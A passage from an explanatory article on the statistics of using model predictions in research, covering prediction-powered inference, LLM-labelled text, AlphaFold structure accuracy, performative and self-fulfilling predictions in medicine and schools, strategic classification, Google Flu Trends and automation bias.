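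θ̂ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ + λ [ (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ f(Xᵢ) ]

Setting λ to 1 gives the original correction, and setting it to 0 gives the estimate from the hand labels alone. The best weight is 0 for the coin-tossing model and about 0.66 for the model in the example, where it reduces the margin from ±2.9 to ±2.6 points.

The idea is much older than machine learning. Survey statisticians have long taken an inexpensive measurement of many people and an expensive one of a few. Angelopoulos and colleagues identify their formula for the average as the *difference estimator* from that field. The inexpensive measurement now often comes from a model whose workings and training data the researcher cannot see. The method suits this situation because the researcher needs to know only how far the model's outputs differ from the measurements.

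### How many measurements the correction saves

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on real data from six fields. One test revisited a study of whether cells make chemical changes more often to the floppy, disordered parts of proteins than to other parts. That study had used AlphaFold's predictions to decide which parts were disordered, and had calculated an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the changes are more common in disordered parts. For the test, they had 10,803 protein positions with measured labels. They repeatedly hid most of the labels and tried to recover the odds ratio.

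Treating the predictions as measurements led to a large overestimate of the odds ratio, with a margin of error far too narrow to include the true value. The corrected analysis needed 316 labels to establish that the odds ratio was above 1, compared with 799 for an analysis that used labels alone. In the other five fields, treating predictions as measurements also gave a margin of error that missed the true value. The correction reduced the number of labels needed by 58% for counting spiral galaxies and 40% for measuring deforestation in the Amazon, but by only about 15% for a study of gene activity.

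These tests met the method's main condition because Angelopoulos and colleagues chose at random which labels to keep. In the voter data, Salerno and colleagues also chose the labels at random, keeping 20% of them. The correction reduced the turnout error from 1.0 points to 0.02 for White voters and from 1.7 to 0.6 for the "Other" group, but raised it from 0.1 to 0.2 for Black voters. The correction has its own random error, so it can make a nearly correct estimate slightly worse.

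The model must also be independent of the cases in the analysis. If the team had adjusted its model until it did well on the 500 papers, the model's errors on those papers would be smaller than on the other 10,000, and the correction would be too small. When no good model exists, the same few labels must both train one and correct it, and setting some aside for training leaves fewer for the correction. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, instead divide the labels into groups and, for each group, train a model on all the others. Every label then contributes to training, and every error comes from a model that was not trained on that case. They found this consistently more precise than setting labels aside.

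### Text labelled by language models

Social scientists often need labels for thousands of texts, such as whether a tweet is hostile or a manifesto sentence is right-wing. They used to pay people to do the labeling, and many now use a language model. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on the practice and found that 85 recommended it, at least under certain conditions. More than half of those 85 did not address how to validate the model's labels.

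Baumann and colleagues then measured how often such labels lead to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published studies and had 18 language models label the texts with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted an error when the model labels led to a different conclusion about whether there was a statistically significant difference, or about its direction.

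The headline error rate was 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. It averages the error rate in cases where the human labels showed a difference and the rate in cases where they showed none. GPT-4o, the best model overall, found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where they did show one, it missed the difference 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Random labels had an error rate of 53%, so the smallest models were only slightly better than chance.

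Random labels produced false differences in only 8% of cases, far fewer than GPT-4o, because random errors affect both groups of texts equally, while a language model's errors may not. Suppose the team with the 10,000 papers compares 5,000 old papers with 5,000 new ones, and 24% of each group are truly positive. The model wrongly labels 2% of the papers in each group negative. It also wrongly labels 6% of the old papers and 10% of the new ones positive, perhaps because it responds to a fashionable phrase (a shortcut). The measured rates will then be 28% for the old papers and 32% for the new ones. With groups this large, the difference will be highly significant on a standard test, although the model is 90% accurate overall.

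High accuracy gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. In one task, a model scored 93% on a standard measure of labelling accuracy and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Agreement between human labellers did not predict which tasks were prone to these errors either. The best warning sign was a result close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, where error rates approached 70%.

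A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no true difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference. For hypotheses with a true difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% and reversed it in 68%. When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, a researcher could still produce a false difference for 70% of the hypotheses and hide a true one for 68%. A reader who sees only the final choice of model and prompt cannot tell whether the researcher tried others. They recommend that researchers register their choices in advance and report every combination they try.

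They also found that the style of prompt hardly mattered. Whether a prompt was detailed or included examples accounted for less than 1% of the variation their analysis could explain. Small changes in wording still move individual results across the significance threshold in both directions, but no style of prompt is reliably safer.

These error rates do not measure how many published findings are false. The study judged errors against the human-labelled result, which is itself an estimate from a limited sample. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the model's labels give 0.051, the comparison counts as an error even though the evidence is nearly the same. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, which may have made the tasks easier than real ones. GPT-4o is now several generations old. Larger models did better in the study, but the gains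 were shrinking. In one model family, moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the error rate only from 37% to 32%.

### Are the model's labels worth using at all?

Baumann and colleagues tested two correction methods related to prediction-powered inference. Both reduced the rate of false differences, and one brought it down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. Mixing human and model labels without a correction left the rate at 30% or more. But the corrected analyses had wider error margins, which raised their rate of missed true differences by up to 60 percentage points.

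Surprisingly, using 1,000 human labels and no language model gave an overall error rate of about 20%, lower on average than any method that used the model's labels. This seems to conflict with the savings that Angelopoulos and colleagues found. In theory, a correction with an automatically tuned weight should do at least as well as human labels alone, but only if there are enough labels to tune the weight well. Salerno and colleagues cite work showing that the theoretical guarantees can fail in small samples. The tasks also differ. Angelopoulos and colleagues mostly used specialised models and estimated one quantity per field, while Baumann and colleagues compared many pairs of groups, and the model's errors may differ between the groups in a pair.

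A team can check how much the model's labels help by comparing the two margins on its own data. If the corrected margin is hardly narrower than the margin from human labels alone, the model's labels add little. However, Baumann and colleagues found one case where adding uncorrected labels from a strong model lowered the overall error rate, which was when researchers had very few human labels.

### Predicted structures in place of measured ones

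AlphaFold's predicted protein structures are probably the most widely available predictions that scientists use in place of measurements. As described in the first section, their backbones differ from those of measured structures. Terwilliger and colleagues also examined the side chains, the small groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone and often do the protein's chemical work. Among the parts that AlphaFold predicted with at least moderate confidence, 20% of side chains were shaped differently from those in the measured structure, and 7% clearly contradicted the X-ray data. When two measured structures of the same protein, crystallised in different ways, were compared, the figures were 6% and 2%.

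They then checked 733 positions that the original publications had discussed, presumably the ones that mattered to the researchers. Again, 7% contradicted the data, so errors were just as common at the important positions.

AlphaFold's confidence value is a useful guide to the size of the error:

| Confidence (out of 100) | Typical error in position | Share off by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
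| Above 90 | 0.6 ångströms | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 ångströms | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 ångströms | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 ångströms | 77% |

This also means that the errors are spread unevenly across proteins. AlphaFold's confidence score is very high for 73% of the positions in proteins from the bacterium *E. coli*, but for only 36% of those in human proteins. Researchers who compare bacterial and human structures without accounting for this could mistake the difference in accuracy for a difference in biology.

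In a predicted protein structure, distances between atoms close to each other are typically accurate to within about 0.1 ångströms, while distances between atoms about 50 ångströms apart are typically off by 0.7 ångströms. The prediction is often right in its details but slightly distorted overall. A structure that would mislead an analysis of the whole protein's shape may therefore still work well for an analysis of one small pocket.

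Newer papers have tested predicted structures in particular uses. *Unified protein–small molecule graph neural networks for binding site prediction* describes a program that finds the pockets where small molecules bind. It did about as well on AlphaFold's predictions for 1,036 proteins as on measured structures. *MPBind* compared predicted and measured structures for five kinds of binding site, using 20 protein chains for each. Its program did slightly better with measured structures for every kind except sites that bind fats, where it did slightly worse, possibly because measured structures are sometimes incomplete.

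*Mutational binding assessment for TCR engineering on experimental and AlphaFold 3 scaffolds* examined 30 complexes of T-cell receptors, the proteins immune cells use to recognise infected cells. AlphaFold 3's predictions of the receptor's framework differed from the measured structures by 0.78 ångströms on average. This error is no larger than the protein's natural movement, since the real framework differs by 0.86 ångströms between its bound and unbound forms. However, the framework varies less between receptors than their other parts do, so it should be among the easiest parts to predict.

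These results support using predicted structures for the tasks tested. The predictions may do worse on unfamiliar proteins, because AlphaFold learned from public databases of measured structures, which may have included some of the test proteins or their close relatives.

Predictions can also speed up measurement without replacing it. An X-ray detector records how bright each scattered beam is but not its phase, the position of the wave in its cycle. Crystallographers need the phase to compute the electron map, and they can recover it by starting from a structure that closely resembles the unknown one. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, AlphaFold's predictions have worked as this starting structure when every known structure had failed. The crystallographer then adjusts the predicted structure to fit the X-ray data, which can expose an error in the prediction.

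### Labels from the wrong population

Prediction-powered inference needs gold-standard labels, and in its basic form they must come from the same population as the unlabelled cases. The protein laboratory's 100 measurements don't meet this requirement, because the laboratory chose those designs for their high scores. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the model overestimated the top 100 by about 1.9 points on average, but the remaining 9,900 by almost nothing. If the laboratory subtracts 1.9 from the average score of those 9,900, its estimate will be about 1.9 points too low.

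The laboratory could avoid this by measuring some designs at random. It could also favour high-scoring designs, as long as it gives every design a known chance of selection and weights the measurements accordingly. One of the methods that Baumann and colleagues tested allows unequal chances, provided that none is zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues also extend their method to certain differences between populations, but the researcher must know or assume what kind of difference it is. If readers label only the papers they find easy to obtain, each paper's chance of selection is unknown and cannot be calculated.

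Researchers also can't easily check whether labelled texts are independent of a commercial model's training data. A language model may have been trained on a public set of labelled texts, and would then make fewer errors on those texts than on new ones. A researcher who uses that set for the correction will underestimate the model's errors and can't detect this from the results. Using freshly labelled texts avoids the problem.

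The correction is impossible without a gold standard. Salerno and colleagues give the example of sorting individual cells into types that no one has defined independently.

### Testing a hypothesis with a rough prediction

A researcher who only wants to know whether an effect exists can use a much cruder prediction. *Optimal Inference with Black-box Predictions* (Kania, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) shows this for an idealised problem. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a drug has any effect on the activity of 10,000 genes, and measures the change in each with independent, normally distributed noise. The true changes form a list of d = 10,000 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in 10,000 dimensions. The arrow has zero length if the drug has no effect, and is otherwise assumed to have length at least ε.

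Without a prediction, the laboratory has to look for a change in every direction, and the number of repeated measurements it needs is proportional to

√d / ε²

Now suppose a model predicts which genes will become more or less active. The laboratory can multiply each measured change by the predicted change and add up the results, which reduces 10,000 numbers to one. If the angle between the predicted arrow and the true one is φ, the number of measurements it needs is proportional to

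1 / (ε² cos² φ)

With 10,000 genes, √d is 100. A prediction that is 60 degrees off has a cosine of 0.5, so the second formula gives 4/ε² instead of 100/ε². Ignoring constant factors, which the theorem does not specify, the laboratory needs about 25 times fewer measurements. The prediction stops helping only when its cosine falls to around d^(−1/4), which here is 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees.

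The same prediction would be a very poor estimate of the drug's effects. Even if the laboratory knew the true length of the arrow and rescaled the prediction as well as possible, the estimate would be off by 87% of that length. The prediction works for the test because it only has to indicate where an effect is likely to be, and the evidence for the effect still comes from the measurements. For the same reason, a bad prediction does not cause false alarms, because if the drug does nothing, the measured changes are noise in every direction.

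Researchers seldom know how good a prediction is, so Kania and colleagues also construct tests that do not require this knowledge. These tests need little extra data for a single prediction, but for several unrelated predictions they may need more, by a factor of up to the square root of the number of predictions. The guarantee also requires that the predictions be made without the data used in the test. If the laboratory chooses the prediction that best matches its measurements and then tests it on those same measurements, it can find an effect in pure noise.

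## Predictions that change what they predict

The corrections in the previous section assume that every case has a true value that doesn't depend on the model's prediction. This holds for a protein in a test tube, which binds or doesn't bind regardless of its score. The assumption can fail when people act on a prediction before they know the outcome. A bank that expects a loan applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use this example in *Performative Prediction* (2020) to introduce *performative* predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict.

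A prediction can influence people's actions in ways that make it come true or stop it from coming true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, which can cause the death. Sometimes people make predictions in order to prevent the predicted outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them.

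### How this differs from ordinary drift

Data can also change for reasons unrelated to any model, as when a laboratory buys a new instrument or a virus mutates. Researchers call a change from any source *concept drift*. Perdomo and colleagues isolate the part that the model causes. They write D(θ) for the population of cases and outcomes that results when people use a model with settings θ, and they judge the model by its average penalty on that population:

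PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

They call this the *performative risk*. The expected error in the first section used a fixed population, but here the settings appear twice because changing them changes both the predictions and the cases. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, the predictions don't influence the cases, and the formula reduces to ordinary expected error.

The framework assumes that using the same model again always produces the same population, so it leaves out drift, meaning changes that the model didn't cause. In practice drift and the model's own effects happen together, and an organisation can't tell from a drop in accuracy alone which one caused it. It could find out by giving the model to a random half of its teams. Drift would affect both halves, while the model's influence would show up mainly in the half that uses it. Retraining on recent data is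 a sensible response to drift, but if the model is performative, the retrained version changes the data again.

### A forecast that makes itself right

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in the 1950s. Suppose the forecast and the result both lie between 0 and 1. If the curve of the result plotted against the forecast has no breaks, it must somewhere meet the diagonal on which the two are equal. A forecaster who publishes that value will be right, even though publishing it affects the result.

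Retraining can find such a point without anyone looking for it. Suppose a research agency publishes a forecast of how many working proteins the average laboratory in a programme will produce next year. A higher forecast attracts more money, and the result is always

result = 10 + ½ × forecast

The agency starts with a forecast of 10. Each year it "retrains" by adopting last year's result as its new forecast:

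| Year | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.375 | 0.625 |
| Eventually | 20 | 20 | 0 |

A forecast of 20 is exactly right, but half of the result occurs only because of the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* when retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. From then on, the agency's records contain only forecasts of 20 followed by results of 20, so nobody could tell from them that the forecast influences the result, or find a reason to doubt it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers.

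### When retraining settles

In this example the error halves every year because each extra point of forecast adds half a point to the result. If each extra point added 1.2 points, the forecasts would keep growing, from 10 to 22 to 36.4 and so on. If it subtracted one point, they would alternate between 10 and 0 forever. The forecasts settle only if a one-point change in the forecast moves the result by less than one point in either direction.

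Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

ε measures how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. The smoothness β limits how much a change in the data can alter the direction in which training pushes the settings. The curvature γ measures how steeply the penalty rises as the settings move away from their best value. For the agency's forecast with a squared-error penalty, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1, which holds because ε is ½. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining may never settle if any of their conditions fails.

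Cutoffs violate the condition on ε. Suppose doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk of falling ill is at least 50%, treatment always works, and untreated patients always fall ill. If the model predicts 100% for everyone, doctors treat everyone and nobody falls ill. The retrained model then predicts 0%, so doctors treat nobody and everyone falls ill. The next retraining returns the prediction to 100%, and no stable prediction exists.

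Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the requirement of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice", because doctors and schools commonly act on cutoffs. They remove this requirement by letting the user switch at random between several models. In the example, the doctors could choose at random, with equal odds, between a model that predicts 50% and one that predicts slightly less. Half the patients would then fall ill, and no single prediction would fit the records better. Their method finds a stable mixture with far fewer trial deployments than earlier methods, which matters to an organisation that can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. But the deployments needed still increase with the number of adjustable settings, and the proof requires a convex penalty, which deep neural networks do not have.

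### Why a settled model can be a bad one

The mixture in the last example is stable, yet half the patients fall ill even though a treatment that always works is available. Stability only means that the predictions fit the data that result from using them. If the agency's formula described infections instead of proteins, the settled forecast of 20 would be accurate, and 20 infections would occur. An official who always announced 0 would be wrong by 10 every year, but only 10 infections would occur.

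*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues does not cover the case where nobody uses a model. The paper therefore separates the effect of retraining a model from the effect of deploying one. At the settled forecast of 20, retraining has no effect. Having no forecast here has the same effect as a forecast of 0, so using the forecast of 20 has added 10 to the result.

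A stable model need not even be the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their formulas apply equally well to research projects. Imagined projects of two kinds illustrate the point. If the model predicts a 50% chance of success for both kinds, 70% of the first and 30% of the second succeed. Projects with higher predictions get more funding, so each ten points that a prediction lies above or below 50% moves the true success rate two points in the same direction. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, which exactly match the resulting success rates. If a model predicts 83% and 17% instead, the true rates are only about 77% and 23%. Yet its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its exaggerated predictions move the success rates further from 50% and so make the results easier to predict.

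Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of reducing error *steering*, as opposed to learning. An evaluator who looks only at accuracy cannot distinguish the two. For example, a funding model's accuracy could improve just because the projects it rates poorly lose funding and then fail.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters who may randomise can always find predictions that on average match the outcomes they influence, even within many chosen groups. But such predictions can be worthless. In his example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher, so no single forecast is exactly right. Switching evenly between 50% and a hair above it is right on average, but the squared error is about 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% for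 a coin toss. A forecast of 0% is off by one point on average, but its squared error is only 0.01.

### A harmful prognosis that looks accurate

Many medical models predict an outcome to help doctors decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a model can harm patients while its measured accuracy stays the same or rises.

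Their example is hypothetical but medically realistic. A centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

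Some invented figures show what happens to the accuracy. Suppose the centre has 50 patients of each type, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours:

| | Slow tumours: survivors | Fast tumours: survivors | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 35 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 60 of 100 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow tumours treated | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 50 of 100 | 0.70 |

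Ten more patients die, and the AUC (the ranking measure used for the X-ray and sepsis models) rises by 0.10. The model ranks patients better because using it has widened the gap between the two groups. An evaluator who saw only the last column would recommend keeping the model.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a deliberately simple case. The model uses one yes-or-no feature. Doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and now treat only those patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a cutoff. The mix of patients does not change. Treatment therefore changes for only one of the two groups, and the direction in which the AUC moves reveals whether that group got better or worse:

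| Who gets treatment under the model | Previous policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

A preventive drug for people at high risk of a heart attack belongs in the last row. If the drug works, those people have fewer heart attacks, the two groups become more alike, and the AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model because its accuracy had fallen would lose a tool that helps patients.

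When doctors reserve treatment for patients with a good prognosis, a prediction model is self-fulfilling if the treatment helps both these patients and those with a poor prognosis. It is also harmful if its use causes someone to lose treatment they would otherwise have received. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on old data, so even a very accurate model can be self-fulfilling and harmful. In simulations, such models also appeared with moderate treatment effects, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

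Another common check is whether the model is *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, half of the patients with a predicted survival of 50% do survive. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 30% of them now survive, so it would fail this check. But it would also fail if it had saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed no one's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Retraining would restore calibration without undoing the harm. The new model would predict 30% for fast tumours, doctors would continue to withhold radiotherapy, and 30% of these patients would survive.

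They argue that the best test is a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier, but other changes in care during the same period can distort the result. Their own table can be used to check for past harm, but it can't replace a trial. Real models use many features, and real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so how often such harm occurs is still unknown.

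It can also be hard to tell whether a prediction fulfilled itself in a single case. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If a patient is predicted to die and does so after doctors withdraw treatment, the prediction may have led to the death or the patient may have died anyway, and the record of the death looks the same in both cases.

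### Models that spoil their own training data

When a prediction helps prevent the outcome it predicts, the harm appears after the model is next retrained. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with a certain warning sign would die, and a model alerts doctors whenever the risk is above 30%. The doctors respond and save half of those 40. The new records show a death rate of 20%, so the retrained model gives no alert. Without the alerts, 40 of the next 100 patients die. Treatment also made the asthma patients in an earlier section look safe, but their doctors had acted on their own judgement, whereas here the model's alerts led to the misleading records.

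Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this with 130,000 intensive-care admissions from hospitals in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked. They set each model to flag 90% of the patients who would have the bad outcome, and measured its *specificity*, the share of the other patients it did not flag.

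After one retraining, the specificity of a model that predicted death fell by 9% to 39%. Specificity was also 8% to 15% lower when the death model was built after a kidney-injury model was already in use. When both models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. No method of updating the models worked in every setting.

These losses are simulated, and their ranges are wide because they reflect different assumptions about how doctors behave, which a real hospital would rarely know in advance. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes such models as potential victims of their own success because the mechanism needs only a model that people follow and a treatment that works.

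Vaid and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have to record when a model influenced care. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes using such records to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions have affected. This reduces the distortion but leaves less data to learn from. If doctors act on nearly every alert, the few high-risk patients whose care they don't change will be an unusual group.

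Deployed systems often lack such records. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a system in Wisconsin that gave schools a dropout risk score for every student in grades 6 to 9 from 2012 to 2023. The state did not prescribe how schools should use the scores, and it did not systematically collect data on how they used them. If a student with a high risk score graduated, no one can tell from the records whether the score was wrong or a teacher stepped in.

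Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated the same system with nearly a decade of data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). They found that its scores sorted students accurately by risk. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they could not rule out that it had no effect. A performative effect is possible wherever people see a prediction, but its size depends on how they respond, and in Wisconsin it was at most modest.

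### Candidates that nobody tests

A prediction can also determine whether anyone observes an outcome, without changing the outcome itself. A bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. The protein laboratory tests its 100 top-scored designs and never learns which of the other 9,900 would have bound. The tests can show that the model overrated a design, but not that it scored a good design too low to be tested.

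*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such a mistake can become permanent. In its hypothetical example, a hospital offers ECMO, a treatment that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model puts stem-cell transplant patients below the cutoff, so none of them receives ECMO. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, acting on the prediction would worsen their outcomes and prevent the hospital from collecting the data needed to correct the model.

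The laboratory can look for missed binders by using some of its tests on randomly chosen rejected designs. In the original example, one design in a hundred binds, and ten of the top 100 do. That leaves 90 binders among the 9,900 rejected designs, a rate of 0.9%. Suppose instead that the model wrongly gives low scores to a protein family that makes up a fifth of the rejected designs, and that half of that family binds. The laboratory is then missing about 1,000 binders. If it tests only the top 100, it finds ten binders in either case and cannot tell which case it is in.

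Each test that it moves from the bottom of the top 100 to a random rejected design costs it at most about a tenth of a binder:

| Random tests (out of 100) | Binders given up, at most | Chance of finding a binder from the blind spot | If no random design binds, the hit rate among rejected designs is probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 41% | 45% |
| 10 | 1 | 65% | 26% |
| 20 | 2 | 88% | 14% |
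| 50 | 5 | 99% | 6% |

The last column gives 95% upper limits. With twenty random tests, the laboratory would therefore lose at most two of its ten binders and would very likely discover the blind spot. It would learn little if the model is sound. With a true rate of 0.9%, there is an 83% chance that none of the 20 binds, and that result is compatible with any rate up to 14%, so it would not rule out small mistakes.

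Besides serving this check, the random results provide labels for designs whose chance of selection is known, which the correction methods in the previous section need. They also give the laboratory examples that the model did not rank highly to use in retraining. The laboratory could improve its odds of finding the blind spot by testing a few designs from every protein family instead of sampling purely at random, although this helps only if the blind spot is concentrated in particular families.

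Other fields can sometimes get the missing information without extra tests. The ATLAS astronomers can check their discarded alerts because other telescopes report to the same international register, but chemists have no such register for molecules that nobody has made.

### People who adapt to a score

Unlike proteins, loan applicants and scientists often know their scores and can try to raise them. Machine-learning researchers study this adversarial variant of Goodhart's law as *strategic classification*, which Perdomo and colleagues treat as a special case of performative prediction. They simulated a bank whose applicants alter some features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look more creditworthy. Each applicant changes a feature more if it has a larger weight in the bank's formula and is easier to change. The changes don't affect who defaults, so they make the inputs less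 informative.

Most work on strategic classification starts from people's goals and costs. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains, the performative framework instead assumes only that people's behaviour changes smoothly when the model does. It is therefore more general, but a designer cannot use it to predict which inputs people will fake.

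Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight measured this directly in a field experiment in Kenya (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2020). Some digital lenders score applicants by how they use their phones. The researchers built a smartphone app that worked similarly and paid participants according to how an algorithm classified them from their phone use. By offering people money to change particular habits, they estimated how costly each habit was to change. They then built scoring rules that put less weight on habits that were easy to change.

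When participants knew which rule was being used, these rules classified them more accurately than rules built by the standard method. The standard method fits its weights as closely as possible to old data, so a test on held-out data from the same period would favour the rule that performs worse once people know it. The experiment also shows that a scoring rule can still work after it is published. But the remedy requires an estimate of how difficult each input is to fake, which is much harder to obtain for a model that reads free text.

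### Scoring papers for replicability

A finding *replicates* if other researchers repeat the study and get the same result. Replications are expensive, so Wu Youyou, Yang Yang and Brian Uzzi trained a model to estimate from a paper's text how likely its findings are to replicate. In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers over the past two decades* (2023), they applied it to 14,126 psychology papers from six leading journals. The estimates differed between subfields. They were lower for experiments than for other studies, and lower for papers that got more media attention.

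In their reply, *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023), Molly Crockett, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues doubted that such a model is a sound basis for judging research. The wording it relies on may be only a shortcut. Scoring 14,126 papers does not answer this objection, because only actual replications can show whether the scores are right, and few of those papers have had one.

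Strategic adaptation is a separate concern. It does not apply to the published estimates, because researchers wrote those papers before the model existed. It would apply if journals or funders began to use the scores. In the Kenyan experiment, people had to change their daily habits to improve a score. A psychologist could try to improve one by having a language model reword a manuscript, which would take a few minutes and make the finding no more likely to replicate.

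Funders could also use the scores to choose which studies to repeat. This use is more defensible because the replication then tests the finding directly. Funders would still need to repeat some studies chosen at random, because if they repeated only those with low scores, they would never discover which high-scoring findings are false.

### Google Flu Trends

Writers often cite Google Flu Trends as a prediction system that feedback ruined. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate current flu levels from Google searches. Its target was the official US figure for doctor visits with flu-like illness, which appeared only after a delay. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues, examined the system's failure. From August 2011 the system's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and early in 2013 news reports said it was predicting more than double the official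 figure.

Much of this was poor modelling. Google had chosen from 50 million search terms those that best matched 1,152 data points, so some were bound to match by chance. Many of the terms followed winter instead of the flu, and the original version missed the unseasonal swine flu outbreak of 2009. Lazer and colleagues also found that a simple projection from the delayed official figures was more accurate than Flu Trends.

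They also blamed changes to the search engine. Google had begun to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses, which probably led more people to search for flu terms. That is feedback between a company's product and its data, but the flu estimates did not cause it, so for Flu Trends it was ordinary drift. Google attributed the error in the 2012–13 season to heavy news coverage of flu, which it said had prompted healthy people to search. This cannot explain the season before, when the estimates were already more than 50% too high.

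Flu Trends would have been performative in the strict sense if its published estimates had led people to search for flu or to avoid catching it. News reports about the estimates may have had some such effect, but the known faults are enough to explain a persistent error without it. Lazer and colleagues tested a remedy that also addressed drift and bad modelling. They combined the search data with recent official figures and updated the combination regularly, which gave better estimates than either source alone.

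## Automation bias: how experts treat a model's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking, even against one's own evidence. Suppose the laboratory's biochemist notices a sticky patch on the surface of candidate 37, a sign that the protein may clump in solution. She would normally reject the design, but she approves it because the model gave it a high score. A held-out test cannot reveal this mistake, because it evaluates the model without her.

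Van Zyl (2026) explains in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* that the bias leads to errors of commission and omission. In a *commission* error, someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as the biochemist did. In an *omission* error, someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them to. For example, if a program that flags designs likely to clump misses candidate 37, the biochemist may never look at its surface.

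The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, in research on pilots and cockpit automation. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the field and linked the bias to *complacency*, in which people check a system less as they come to trust it. Most recent experiments come from medicine, especially radiology, where researchers can show many readers the same image and know the right answer.

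### Trust, anchoring and aversion

An expert shows automation bias if she gives too little weight to evidence against a model's advice, whether she already has that evidence or could easily get it. Following advice that turns out to be wrong is not always a bias. If the model is right 95% of the time, the expert is right 80% of the time and she has no other information about a case, following the model is the best policy, even though it will be wrong in one case out of 20.

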